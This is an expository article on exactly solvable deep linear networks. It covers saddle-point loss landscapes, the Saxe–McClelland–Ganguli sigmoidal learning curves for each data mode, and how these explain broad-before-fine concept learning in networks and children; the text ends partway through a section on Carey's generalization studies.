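# Exactly solvable deep linear networks and the order in which neural networks learn concepts

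## What a deep linear network is and why it is studied

A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear functions that ordinary networks apply between their layers, so it only multiplies its input by a series of matrices. Such networks have little practical use, since a single matrix can compute anything the whole series computes. Theorists study them because the whole course of their training can be solved exactly under certain conditions, and because their error goes through long plateaus and sudden drops, as the error of ordinary networks often does. In the exact solution, the network learns stronger statistical patterns in its data before weaker ones.

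### How a network trains

A neural network uses layers of units to turn one list of numbers, the input, into another, the output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the activity in the layer before it, and training adjusts the weights. The weights between two neighbouring layers form a matrix, with a row for each receiving unit and a column for each sending unit. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. In an ordinary network, a unit also passes its sum through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

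Each training example pairs an input with its correct output. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, and work on deep linear networks nearly always uses the squared error. The gradient of the loss lists its slope with respect to every weight. Gradient descent repeatedly computes these slopes and changes each weight by a small step against its slope. As the steps shrink towards zero, the path of the weights becomes a smooth curve that obeys the differential equation $dW/dt = -\nabla L$, where $W$ stands for the weights and $L$ for the loss. This limit, called gradient flow, is an idealisation, but it lets theorists replace a long simulation with calculus.

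Practitioners usually start training from random weights, and the size of these weights matters a great deal. Most of the theory here assumes small initial weights, so the untrained network's output is close to zero for any input.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of a training run as the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule, and counts the initial weights as part of the learning rule. All of these are known, and researchers can record every weight and gradient at every step, which is more than most sciences can measure about what they study. On this view, training is hard to understand because the parts interact in complex ways.

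### A single matrix in disguise

In symbols, a deep linear network computes

$$f(x) = W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1 x, \qquad L \geq 2,$$

where $x$ is the input and each $W$ is a weight matrix. This is also the definition in the most recent survey of the subject, by Wendin and Altafini (2025), *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*. The product of the matrices is itself a matrix, and that is why the model long looked pointless. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, reported the usual complaints: linear units can compute only linear functions, and anyone can collapse several layers of them into one by multiplication. Worse, the best linear map has a known formula. Fukumizu (1998), in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, conceded that it is "practically absurd" to look for it by gradient descent.

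The interest lies in the route to the answer. For a network with one weight matrix $W$, gradient flow on the squared error is

$$\tau \frac{dW}{dt} = \Sigma^{yx} - W\Sigma^{x}.$$

Here $\Sigma^{yx}$ is the input-output correlation matrix, a table of how strongly each input feature goes with each output feature in the training data. $\Sigma^{x}$ is the corresponding table for pairs of input features, and $\tau$ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. The right-hand side is whatever the network still has to learn. With two weight matrices the equations become

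$$\tau \frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^{T}\left(\Sigma^{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma^{x}\right), \qquad \tau \frac{dW_2}{dt} = \left(\Sigma^{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma^{x}\right)W_1^{T}.$$

The bracket is again what remains to learn, but it is now multiplied by the other layer's weights. In a network with one unit per layer, a second-layer weight of 0.01 makes the first-layer weight change a hundred times more slowly than the weight of a single-layer network with the same remaining error. As the weights in one layer grow, those in the other change faster. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) point out in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* that the equations are therefore coupled and nonlinear, with products of up to three weights.

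A deep linear network's output is a linear function of its input, but not of the weights that training changes, because the output depends on a product of those weights.

Deep linear networks are useful for isolating the effect of depth. If the hidden layers are wide enough, a deep linear network can represent exactly the same functions as a single matrix, so any difference in how the two learn must come from the layering. A hidden layer narrower than both the input and the output is a bottleneck, which reduces the range of functions the network can represent. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (2026) uses the model to separate the effect of depth on learning from its effect on which functions a network can represent.

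### Patterns in the data as modes

The input-output correlation matrix can be large, and its individual entries reveal little about the order of learning. A standard tool of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, rewrites it as a sum of simple patterns. The following example comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. A network receives the name of one of four living things and must produce its properties:

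| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each item has an input unit of its own and appears equally often, so this table is the input-output correlation matrix, apart from a constant factor. The decomposition breaks it into four modes. A mode links a group of items to a group of properties, and it has a strength $s$, its singular value:

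| Mode | Items | Properties | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living thing | all four alike | growing most, the others less | √7 ≈ 2.65 |
| Animal or plant | canary and salmon against oak and rose | moving against having roots; flying and swimming, more weakly, against bark and petals | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| Bird or fish | canary against salmon | flying against swimming | 1 |
| Tree or flower | oak against rose | bark against petals | 1 |

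The modes sum to the original table, entry by entry. For "the canary flies", the living-thing mode contributes ¼, the animal-or-plant mode ¼ and the bird-or-fish mode ½, for a total of 1. For "the salmon flies", the bird-or-fish mode contributes −½ instead, so the total is 0.

In general notation, the decomposition is $\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha u_\alpha v_\alpha^{T}$. The vector $v_\alpha$ gives each item's position along the axis of mode $\alpha$, and $u_\alpha$ gives each property's contribution to that mode.

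The distinction between animals and plants emerges from which properties occur together, even though no one labelled the canary an animal in this data. It is stronger than the distinction between birds and fish because it accounts for more of the table. Mode strength matters because it determines how fast a deep linear network that starts from small weights learns the mode.

### Saddles, and why training does not get stuck

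The loss is a function of all the weights, and it can be pictured as a landscape in which training moves downhill. The traditional worry about neural networks was that gradient descent would get stuck in a local minimum and give a bad answer. A local minimum is a point where every small step leads uphill, even though there are lower points elsewhere.

Deep linear networks have a different kind of flat spot. Consider the smallest case, a network with one input, one hidden unit, one output and two weights $a$ and $b$, trained to copy its input. The product $ab$ should equal 1, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$. If both weights are zero, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is zero, because changing either weight alone leaves the product at zero. Raising both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss to about 0.49, while setting one to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 raises it to about 0.51. A point like this,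 where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction, is called a saddle. The network also has infinitely many perfect solutions, such as $a=b=1$ or $a=2$, $b=\tfrac{1}{2}$, which all compute the same function.

By the late 1980s, many simulations had suggested that bad local minima were not a serious problem in practice, but no one had an analytical result to support this. Baldi and Hornik provided one for linear networks with a single hidden layer and squared error. They showed that the loss has only one minimum, counting solutions that compute the same function as one, and that every other point with zero gradient is a saddle. The proof assumes that certain matrices computed from the data are invertible and have distinct eigenvalues, which is true for almost any noisy dataset.

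They also identified the saddles. When the input features are uncorrelated and equally variable, each saddle corresponds to a network that has learned some of the modes completely and the rest not at all. Suppose the network for the four living things has only two hidden units, so it can learn only two of the four modes. Of the six possible pairs, only the two strongest modes give a minimum. The other five pairs give saddles, as does learning only one mode or none. The table contains twelve ones, so a network that outputs only zeros has a total squared error of 12. The modes have squared strengths of 7, 3, 1 and 1, and learning a mode reduces the error by its squared strength. Learning the best pair leaves an error of 2. A network that has learned "living thing" and "bird or fish" has an error of 4 and is at a saddle, so the loss can still fall.

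Saddles can still slow training. In a companion paper, Baldi noted that saddles with lower error are harder to leave because fewer directions lead down from them. He and Hornik accepted that gradient descent could in principle get stuck at a saddle, though simulations made this look unlikely. Delay is more realistic, since the gradient near a saddle is tiny and the weights barely move.

Baldi and Hornik stated without proof that the loss has the same landscape in networks with several hidden layers. Kawaguchi (2016) proved it in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* for any depth and any layer widths, under similar conditions on the data and with no more outputs than inputs. Kawaguchi also found that, while every saddle in a network with one hidden layer has a direction in which the loss curves downward, some saddles in deeper networks have none, so the loss falls much more gradually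 as the weights move away from them. In the copying example, with three weights instead of two, raising them all from zero to 0.1 lowers the loss by only about 0.001, a tenth as much as before.

Kawaguchi also extended the result to networks with nonlinear units, but that extension deserves less weight because it assumes that the input does not affect which paths through the network are active. This assumption removes most of what the nonlinearity is for.

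### From the landscape to the timetable

Baldi and Hornik had established where training can end, but not how long it takes or what the network learns along the way. In 1998, Fukumizu solved the training equations for networks with one hidden layer whose initial weights are balanced between the two layers. The aim was to understand overtraining, and the solution showed that a network with more hidden units than the task needs can predict new data better in the middle of training than at the end. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues started from a different family of initial weights, in which the modes do not interfere with one another. They obtained a separate learning curve for each mode, including its timing, and could extend the method to deeper networks. Their later work on semantic development, published in a journal in 2019, applied these curves to the question of why children tend to tell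 animals from plants before they tell birds from fish. The model is still being studied, for example in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (October 2026).

Simon and colleagues compare the deep linear network to the harmonic oscillator, the idealised weight on a spring that teaches physicists what to look for in things that vibrate. They want a general theory of training for several reasons, including AI safety, and regard solvable cases as a place to begin. Deep linear networks are bad at real tasks, as Saxe and colleagues acknowledge. On a standard set of handwritten digits, their linear networks did far worse than nonlinear ones can. They argued in 2013 that no one can reasonably hope for a theory of nonlinear networks without first understanding linear ones. That may be true, but it does not show that findings about linear networks also hold for nonlinear ones.

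If plateaus and staged learning appear in a deep network with no nonlinear functions, then nonlinear functions are not necessary to produce them, and depth and the statistics of the data are enough. Whether they have the same cause in a large language model is a separate empirical question.

The order in which a deep linear network learns is worth studying because it follows from statistics that can be measured before training begins. Anyone with the table of four living things can compute its modes in a few lines and write down the order in which the network will learn them. This is harder for a language model, because it is not obvious what the rows and columns of the table should be for text, and a concept people care about may not match any single mode. Even if the order of learning in a language model also follows from measurable statistics, it is unclear whether anyone can predict it,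 and for which concepts.

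## The exact solution: one S-shaped curve for each mode

With the starting weights that Saxe and colleagues chose, the coupled training equations separate into independent equations, one for each mode of the data. The exact solution to each is an S-shaped curve whose timing depends only on the mode strength, the starting strength and the learning rate.

### The equations and what they assume

For one training example with input $x$ and correct output $y$, the network's error is $e = y - W_2W_1x$. Gradient descent with learning rate $\lambda$ adds $\lambda e(W_1x)^T$ to $W_2$ and $\lambda W_2^T e x^T$ to $W_1$. If $\lambda$ is small, the weights hardly change during one pass through the training data, so the changes from all the examples add up. The sum of $yx^T$ over the examples is the input-output correlation matrix $\Sigma^{yx}$, and the sum of $xx^T$ is $\Sigma^x$. The summed updates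 give the gradient-flow equations for the two weight matrices, which both contain the factor $\Sigma^{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma^{x}$.

Time $t$ counts passes through the data, and $\tau = 1/\lambda$, so a learning rate of $\lambda = 0.01$ gives a $\tau$ of 100 passes. In their later paper on semantic development, Saxe and colleagues show that the learning rate must be well below $1/s$ for the strongest mode, because that mode changes fastest.

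The solution also assumes that the input features are uncorrelated and equally variable, so that $\Sigma^x$ is the identity matrix. This is exactly true of the four living things, since each item has its own input unit. The starting weights must be aligned with the modes, meaning that each mode passes through a pattern of hidden activity that no other mode uses. The two layers must also be balanced, meaning that they carry each mode equally strongly at the start. Small random weights are only approximately aligned and balanced.

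Recent work still relies on such conditions. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to some nonlinear networks in *Make Haste Slowly*. They allow correlated inputs if the correlations run along the same axes as the modes, but still assume that the weights are aligned. They consider alignment the stricter requirement, and justify it by noting that networks that start from small weights tend to become aligned during training.

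### Separating the modes

In matrix form, the singular value decomposition of the data is $\Sigma^{yx} = USV^T$, with the item patterns $v_\alpha$ as the columns of $V$, the property patterns $u_\alpha$ as the columns of $U$, and the mode strengths on the diagonal of $S$, which is zero elsewhere. The trick is to describe the weights in terms of these patterns instead of individual units:

$$W_1 = RAV^T, \qquad W_2 = UBR^T.$$

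The columns of $R$ are patterns of hidden activity that have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so $R^TR$ is the identity matrix. $A$ contains the connection strengths from item patterns to hidden patterns, and $B$ contains those from hidden patterns to property patterns.

Multiplying the two layers together makes $R$ cancel, which leaves $W_2W_1 = UBAV^T$. With uncorrelated inputs, the bracket in the training equations is then $U(S-BA)V^T$. Substituting this and cancelling $U$, $V$ and $R$ wherever they meet their own transposes gives

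$$\tau \frac{dA}{dt} = B^T(S-BA), \qquad \tau \frac{dB}{dt} = (S-BA)A^T.$$

So far this only rotates the coordinates and approximates nothing. The gain comes from $S$ being diagonal. If $A$ and $B$ also start out diagonal, then everything on the right-hand side is diagonal, and no entry off the diagonal can ever become nonzero. Each mode then has just two numbers of its own, $a$ from $A$ and $b$ from $B$, which obey

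$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = b(s-ab), \qquad \tau \frac{db}{dt} = a(s-ab).$$

These are the training equations of the two-weight network from the copying example, except that the product has to reach $s$ instead of 1. A large network that starts from aligned weights therefore behaves like a collection of two-weight networks that train in parallel without interacting.

With random starting weights, the entries off the diagonal are not zero, so the modes interact. Saxe and colleagues split this interaction into cooperation, in which the incoming and outgoing weights of one mode strengthen each other and turn towards the same hidden pattern, and competition, in which the weights of different modes push each other towards separate hidden patterns. Competition drives the network towards the aligned state that the solution assumes, but this takes some time.

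### Why the layers stay balanced

The equations for $a$ and $b$ have a conserved quantity, a number that training never changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(a^2-b^2\right) = \frac{2}{\tau}\left[ab(s-ab) - ba(s-ab)\right] = 0.$$

The conserved quantity exists because doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the output unchanged. In physics, Noether's theorem links symmetries like this to conserved quantities such as energy.

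If $a$ and $b$ are equal at the start, they stay equal. If they are small but unequal, they end up nearly equal. Suppose $a=0.05$ and $b=0.01$, so $a^2-b^2=0.0024$. Once the product reaches a mode strength of 1, $a$ is about 1.0006 and $b$ about 0.9994. The fivefold difference has shrunk to about 0.1%, so the assumption of balance is mild for small starting weights. Wendin and Altafini note that real gradient descent conserves $a^2-b^2$ only approximately, because it takes steps of finite size.

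The case where $a$ and $b$ have equal sizes and opposite signs is an exception. If $a=0.1$ and $b=-0.1$, the product rises from −0.01 towards zero and stops there, at the saddle. Any difference in size lets the network eventually escape.

### The S-shaped curve

The product $u = ab$ is the strength of the mode in the network at a given moment. (The letter $u$ on its own is a number, unlike the property pattern $u_\alpha$.) It starts at $u_0$ and has to reach $s$. By the product rule,

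$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)(s-u) = 2u(s-u),$$

where the last step uses $a=b$, which makes both squares equal to $u$. This is the logistic equation, familiar from models of a population that grows until it fills its habitat. While $u$ is small, the factor $s-u$ is nearly constant and $u$ grows exponentially, doubling every $0.35\tau/s$. Growth is fastest at $u=s/2$, and it slows as $u$ approaches $s$.

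To find the whole curve, one collects everything that contains $u$ on one side and integrates:

$$t = \tau\int_{u_0}^{u}\frac{du'}{2u'(s-u')} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{u(s-u_0)}{u_0(s-u)}.$$

Solving for $u$ gives the result of Saxe and colleagues:

$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/u_0}.$$

At $t=0$ this equals $u_0$, and for large $t$ it approaches $s$. Substituting the value of every mode at time $t$ into $W_2W_1$ gives the network's output for any input at that time.

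The S shape depends on the two layers starting with weights of similar size. The general equation is $\tau\,du/dt = \sqrt{c^2+4u^2}\,(s-u)$, where $c = a^2-b^2$ is conserved. When one layer starts with much larger weights than the other, $c^2$ dominates the square root, which then stays nearly constant as $u$ grows, and the slow start disappears.

### The half-learning time

A convenient measure of when the network learns a mode is the moment its strength reaches half of the final value. Setting $u=s/2$ in the integral gives

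$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right).$$

The mode strength $s$ appears both in front of the logarithm and inside it, but the logarithm changes slowly, so doubling $s$ nearly halves the time when the starting strength is small. Saxe and colleagues instead report the time a mode takes to climb from a small value $\epsilon$ to within $\epsilon$ of its final strength. This is about $(\tau/s)\ln(s/\epsilon)$, or twice the half-time, because the curve is symmetrical about its midpoint.

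A network with a single weight matrix, by contrast, learns all the modes at the same time. If $w$ is the strength of a mode in that matrix, then $\tau\,dw/dt = s-w$, and starting from zero the solution is $w(t) = s(1-e^{-t/\tau})$. Each mode reaches half of its final strength $s$ at $t = \tau\ln 2 \approx 0.69\tau$, whatever the value of $s$, because a stronger mode has further to grow but grows proportionally faster.

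In the two-matrix network, the speed has the extra factor $2u$, so $u$ at first grows like money earning compound interest, at a rate set by the mode strength. When every mode starts from the same small value, even a modest difference in this rate produces a large difference in the time it takes to grow several hundredfold.

### Four living things

The canary, salmon, oak and rose show how this works with numbers. Their mode strengths follow from counting shared properties. Each item has three properties, shares two with the other member of its kingdom (canary and salmon, for instance, both grow and move), and shares one with each member of the other kingdom:

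| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The squared mode strengths are the eigenvalues of this table. For the pattern that treats all four items alike, any row gives 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. For animals against plants, it gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. Canary against salmon and oak against rose each give 3 − 2 = 1. The mode strengths are therefore √7, √3, 1 and 1.

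With a starting strength of 0.001 for every mode, the half-times are about 1.49τ for "living thing", 2.15τ for "animal or plant", and 3.45τ for both "bird or fish" and "tree or flower". At a learning rate of 0.01, that is 149, 215 and 345 passes through the data. The next table shows how much of each mode the network has learned at different times, along with the squared error summed over all 28 entries of the original table:

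| Time | Living thing | Animal or plant | Bird or fish, tree or flower | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.1% | 12.0 |
| τ | 7% | 2% | 0.7% | 10.9 |
| 2τ | 94% | 37% | 5% | 3.0 |
| 3τ | 100% | 95% | 29% | 1.0 |
| 4τ | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0.1 |
| 5τ | 100% | 100% | 96% | less than 0.01 |

The error barely falls during the first τ, then drops by about two thirds of its initial value during the second. A single-matrix network with the same learning rate has learned 63% of every mode after one τ, and its error has fallen to 1.6. The hidden layer spreads the modes out in time here but does not make learning faster.

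The stages in this example overlap quite a lot. When the network has learned 94% of the strongest mode, it has learned 37% of the next. Smaller starting weights separate the stages better. At a starting strength of one millionth, the half-times become 2.79τ, 4.15τ and 6.91τ. Each mode still takes about $2.2\tau/s$ to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength, but the wait before the rise is longer, so the rise takes up a smaller share of the total time.

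Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, make this exact by letting the starting weights shrink towards zero and measuring time in units proportional to the logarithm of $1/u_0$. In this limit, each S-shaped curve becomes a vertical step at a time proportional to $1/s$. They also prove that modes arrive one after another under ordinary gradient descent if the steps are small enough, which matters because computers train networks in discrete steps rather than by gradient flow.

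These times apply when the modes start with equal strength. A weaker mode can be learned first if it has a large enough head start.

### What more layers do

The same method works for a network of $L$ weight matrices. If the matrices are aligned and balanced, each contributes the same factor $a$ to a mode, so the mode's strength in the network is $u=a^L$. The gradient for one matrix contains the factors of all the others, which gives $\tau\,da/dt = a^{L-1}(s-a^L)$. Since $du/dt = La^{L-1}\,da/dt$, the strength obeys

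$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = L\,u^{2-2/L}(s-u).$$

For $L=1$ this is the single-matrix equation, and for $L=2$ it is the logistic equation. As $L$ increases, the exponent of $u$ rises from 0 through 1 towards 2. Because $u$ starts far below 1, a higher exponent makes its initial growth much slower. For a mode of strength 1 that starts at 0.001, the initial speed is about 1 with one matrix, 0.002 with two and 0.0003 with three, in units of $1/\tau$.

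Applied to the four living things, again with a starting strength of 0.001, the equation gives these half-times:

| Mode strength | One matrix | Two matrices | Three matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| √7 | 0.69τ | 1.49τ | 3.55τ |
| √3 | 0.69τ | 2.15τ | 5.36τ |
| 1 | 0.69τ | 3.45τ | 9.14τ |

The comparison favors the deeper network because starting at 0.001 requires each factor to be 0.1 with three matrices, but only about 0.03 with two. If the factors were 0.1 in both networks, the two-matrix network would start at 0.01, and its weakest modes would reach half strength after 2.30τ.

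Depth also changes how the wait depends on the starting strength. With two matrices, the wait grows with the logarithm of $1/u_0$, so dividing $u_0$ by ten adds about $1.15\tau/s$. With three or more, the wait is roughly

$$\frac{\tau}{(L-2)\,s\,u_0^{\,1-2/L}},$$

which is a power of $1/u_0$. For a mode of strength 1, reducing the starting strength from 0.001 to 0.0001 moves the half-time from 3.45τ to 4.61τ with two matrices, but from 9.14τ to 20.7τ with three.

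This longer wait makes the stages easier to tell apart. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, call learning incremental if the network almost finishes one mode before the next has changed much. They prove that this requires an exponentially small starting strength for two matrices when the mode strengths are close together, but only a polynomially small one for deeper networks. For example, if two modes have strengths of 1.1 and 1, and the stronger must reach 90% before the weaker reaches 10%, the starting strength has to be below about $4\times10^{-21}$ with two matrices, while 0.00009 is small enough with three. Clean stages between similar modes are therefore much more plausible in networks with several hidden layers than in the two-matrix case, which has the simplest formula.

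At a fixed learning rate, adding matrices lengthens the wait only up to a point, after which the speed-up from the factor $L$ in the equation outweighs the added delay. For a mode of strength 1 starting at 0.001, the wait peaks at roughly 32τ with about a dozen matrices and then shrinks. Saxe and colleagues noticed that it tends to zero as the depth goes to infinity, but only because the equation treats time as continuous. Real gradient descent becomes unstable in very deep networks unless the learning rate falls in proportion to $1/L$. With the learning rate scaled this way, the learning time rises with depth towards a finite limit. This limit can still be long, because the extra delay relative to a network with two matrices is proportional to $1/u_0$.

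They checked this on images of handwritten digits, using linear networks with 2 to 99 weight matrices. All the networks started from aligned weights with a starting strength of 0.001, and for each depth they used the fastest of twenty learning rates. As the theory predicts, the learning times levelled off as depth increased, and the best learning rate fell roughly as $1/L$.

### How well the formula matches simulated networks

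The exact solution requires specially prepared starting weights, so Saxe and colleagues tested whether ordinary ones would give similar curves, using 32 items and 1,000 features. They generated the features with a method from a companion paper, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), *Learning hierarchical category structure in deep neural networks*. The items are at the ends of a five-level tree that splits in two at every level. Each feature starts at the top as +1 or −1, with equal probability, and has a 0.1 probability of flipping sign on each branch on the way down. Items that separate low in the tree therefore have similar features.

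The networks had 32 hidden units, a learning rate of 0.0005 and a starting strength of $10^{-6}$. For data of this kind, the expected mode strengths range from about 81 for the pattern common to all the items to about 19 for the sixteen modes that separate the closest pairs. The strongest mode should be halfway to full strength after about 225 passes through the data, and the sixteen weakest after about 880, according to the half-time formula.

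Saxe and colleagues tested the formula against two kinds of simulated network. One was linear and started from small random weights, so its modes could compete. The other was nonlinear, with hidden units that apply the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. Because a nonlinear network has no single matrix $W_2W_1$ to decompose, they computed the correlations between its inputs and its actual outputs at each moment, and measured how much of each mode of the data those correlations contained.

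They plotted seven of the 32 modes, from the strongest to nearly the weakest. Both kinds of network produced S-shaped curves, which the formula approximated reasonably well, though the simulated networks tended to learn somewhat later than predicted. They measured this delay as a fraction of the predicted half-time across 100 runs from different random weights. They attributed it to competition between modes and, in the tanh network, also to the squashing of large values.

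The result for linear networks is good evidence that the special starting weights are a convenience, and that small random ones lead to nearly the same timetable. The tanh result is weaker support for the theory than it may seem, because tanh is almost a straight line for inputs close to zero, so a tanh network with tiny weights is nearly linear. It stays nearly linear through the long wait before a mode takes off, which makes up most of the half-time. The data also suited the theory, since the inputs were uncorrelated and a linear network could fit the features perfectly. Saxe and colleagues warned that the match with nonlinear networks was "likely to be problem dependent", and that their solutions should not stay accurate once a network's activity leaves the nearly linear range.

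## From modes to concepts: why broad distinctions come first

The branching tree that supplied the data for those simulations is a simple model of evolution. In their later work on semantic development, Saxe and colleagues proved that data from such a tree has modes that match the tree's branches, and that broader branches have stronger modes. A deep linear network that starts from small weights therefore separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. They offered this as an explanation of why children seem to learn concepts in the same order.

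### Why the modes match the branches

A feature has a value of +1 or −1, which occasionally flips as it passes down the tree. Fur is a rough analogy, since it appeared in one ancestor and persists in most of that ancestor's descendants.

Suppose that the tree splits in two at each of three levels, which gives eight items, and that the probability of a flip is 0.1. The overlap between two items is the average product of their features, which is 1 if the items agree on every feature and 0 if they agree on half of them. Each branch on the path between two items multiplies the expected overlap by 0.8, so it is 0.64 for the closest pairs, 0.41 for items that separate one level higher, and 0.26 for items that separate at the top.

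Any split in the tree defines a pattern that assigns +1 to the items on one side, −1 to the items on the other side and 0 to all the rest. An item outside the split overlaps equally with both sides, so the two contributions cancel. An item inside the split overlaps more with its own side than with the other, and the difference is the same for every item inside. The pattern is therefore an eigenvector of the table of overlaps, with this difference as its eigenvalue, which makes it the item pattern of a mode. The same rule gave 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 for animals against plants in the four-item dataset.

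To get the mode strength, one multiplies the eigenvalue by the number of features and takes the square root. With 1,000 features, the eight items have these modes:

| What the mode separates | Number of modes | Eigenvalue | Mode strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all eight items alike) | 1 | 3.51 | 59 |
| Two groups of four | 1 | 1.41 | 38 |
| Two pairs within a group | 2 | 0.82 | 29 |
| Two items within a pair | 4 | 0.36 | 19 |

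The order is the same in any regularly branching tree. If $P$ is the number of items, $M_k$ the number of branching points at level $k$, and $q_k$ the overlap between two items whose last common ancestor is at level $k$, then the eigenvalue for level $l$ is

$$\lambda_l = P\sum_{k=l}^{D-1}\frac{q_k-q_{k-1}}{M_k}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of levels, $q_{-1}$ is zero, and the items count as the last level. Every term in the sum is positive because closer relatives overlap more, which is the only fact about how features mutate that the proof uses. The sum for a finer level has fewer terms, so it is smaller. If each branching point has many branches, the time to learn a level grows exponentially with its depth in the tree.

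In the exact solution, an item's hidden activity along a mode's axis is the item's position on that axis multiplied by $\sqrt{u}$, where $u$ is the mode's current strength in the network. The canary and the salmon produce almost the same hidden activity until the bird-or-fish mode grows, and then their activities diverge. This gradual splitting of groups into subgroups is progressive differentiation. Saxe and colleagues call it an "inevitable consequence" of training a deep network on hierarchical data, which is true for a linear network with small, equal starting strengths. They used artificial datasets and did not measure whether a child's experience has a hierarchical structure.

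### Evidence from children and earlier simulations

Rogers and McClelland (2003), in *Semantic Cognition*, reviewed the evidence that children learn broad distinctions first. In 1979, the psychologist Frank Keil reported asking children from kindergarten to sixth grade whether it was silly to say, for example, that a rock could be an hour long. One kindergartner thought it made sense to call a recess, a flower, a chair or milk heavy, but not a secret. Keil could arrange each child's answers in a tree, and older children's trees had more branches because they drew more distinctions.

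Infants cannot answer questions, so Jean Mandler and Laraine McDonough watched which toys they played with. They gave each infant a series of toy birds, one at a time for 15 seconds, and then offered a new bird and a toy plane. Nine-month-olds preferred the plane, which suggests they noticed it was a different kind of thing. Infants showed no such preference between more similar categories, such as dogs and horses, until 12 months.

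Critics suspected that the infants were responding to how the toys looked. Mandler and McDonough had tried to rule this out by choosing a new bird that looked less like the earlier birds than the plane did. Sabina Pauen later tested infants with furniture and animals that adults had rated as more similar across the two categories than within them. Infants of 10 and 11 months still distinguished the categories, but only the 11-month-olds reliably distinguished individual objects within them. This is reasonable evidence that broad distinctions come first, although in these studies they came only one to three months before fine ones.

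Rogers and McClelland also showed the same order in a nonlinear network designed by David Rumelhart. The network received one of eight living things together with a relation, such as "can" or "has", and had to produce every correct completion. After 50 passes through the data, the hidden activity was much the same for all eight items. After 100 passes it separated plants from animals, and after 150 it also separated trees from flowers and birds from fish.

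They explained this by coherent covariation, meaning that some properties are present or absent together across many items. Learning that an item moves, has skin and is an animal requires the same changes to the weights, so these changes add up. A property that varies on its own lacks this reinforcement. Although three of the eight items were yellow and only two could fly, the network learned that the canary can fly before it learned that the canary is yellow, because flying occurs with wings and feathers. Mode strength makes this idea precise by measuring how many items and properties vary together, and how consistently, so a frequent but isolated property can still be learned late.

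### Temporary false beliefs

In a deep linear network, the prediction for a single fact can get worse for a while even though the total error keeps falling. Learning by association could therefore produce false beliefs that no one taught, such as some children's belief that worms have bones. Some psychologists had taken such beliefs as evidence against learning by association, because they expected it to make each belief steadily more accurate.

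The modes' contributions to "the salmon flies" (+0.25 from living thing, +0.25 from animal or plant and −0.5 from bird or fish) add up to the correct value of 0, but the network learns them at different times. With a starting strength of 0.001, the prediction is 0.02 after one τ and 0.30 after two. It peaks at about 0.38 after 2.6τ, which is 260 passes at a learning rate of 0.01, and then falls to 0.13 by 4τ. Smaller starting weights make the peak error larger, and it reaches 0.48 at a starting strength of one millionth.

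The network makes these errors because it averages over items it cannot yet distinguish. When it has learned only the living-thing mode, it gives each of the four items their average properties. Once it has also learned the animal-or-plant mode, it gives both animals the average properties of an animal. Half the animals in the data fly, so its prediction that the salmon flies approaches 0.5, the best prediction possible until it can distinguish the salmon from the canary. Its prediction that the oak moves also goes wrong, peaking at about 0.3 after 1.8τ, before the network has separated plants from animals.

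A network with a single weight matrix never makes this kind of error. It learns the same fraction of every mode at the same time, so the three contributions to "the salmon flies" cancel throughout training. More generally, Saxe and colleagues proved that each of its predictions moves in only one direction. In a deep network, the error's duration is roughly proportional to the difference in strength between the two modes involved.

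Rogers and McClelland had already seen such errors in the nonlinear network. The pine was the only plant without leaves in their training data. After 1,500 passes and about 150 corrections on this point, the network still strongly predicted that the pine has leaves. Its hidden activity for the pine was still close to its activity for the other plants, so their leaves affected the prediction.

This shows that learning by association can produce false beliefs, but the network's errors resemble children's less closely than they seem to. A child who thinks that worms have bones has probably never seen the inside of a worm, whereas every pass through the network's training data includes the fact that the salmon does not fly. The child may be extending a fact about familiar animals to an unfamiliar one, a separate effect that the model also produces.

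### Generalization that narrows

Susan Carey asked children of different ages whether unfamiliar animals had certain biological properties. Four-year-olds answered according to how much the animal resembled a person, so they were more likely to say that an aardvark breathes or has bones than that a dodo does, and least likely to say so of a worm. By the age of ten, children attributed breathing to all animals but bones mainly to vertebrates. When Carey taught children that people have an unfamiliar organ, such as a spleen, older children attributed it to fewer other things than younger children did.

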